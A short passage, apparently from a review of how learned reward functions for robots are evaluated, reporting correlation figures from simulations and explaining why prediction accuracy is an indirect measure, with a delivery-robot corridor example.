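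In further simulations with a car-like robot, a driving task and a robot arm that serves drinks, the average Spearman correlation between the closeness of the weights and the reward collected was only 0.42 to 0.56. The collected reward can be measured directly, but results in one setting may not carry over to another. The average correlation between training and test settings was 0.45 for the car-like robot, 0.76 for the driving task and 0.80 for the arm, and in some cases the correlation was negative.

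Wilde and Alonso-Mora classify prediction accuracy, the measure closest to the TAC, as indirect because it depends on which comparisons the test contains. For example, in runs from a building with wide corridors, the delivery robot might never have to choose between getting stuck and knocking someone over. Before training, an engineer who plans to use the robot in a building with narrower corridors should record new runs there and ask the stakeholder to compare them.
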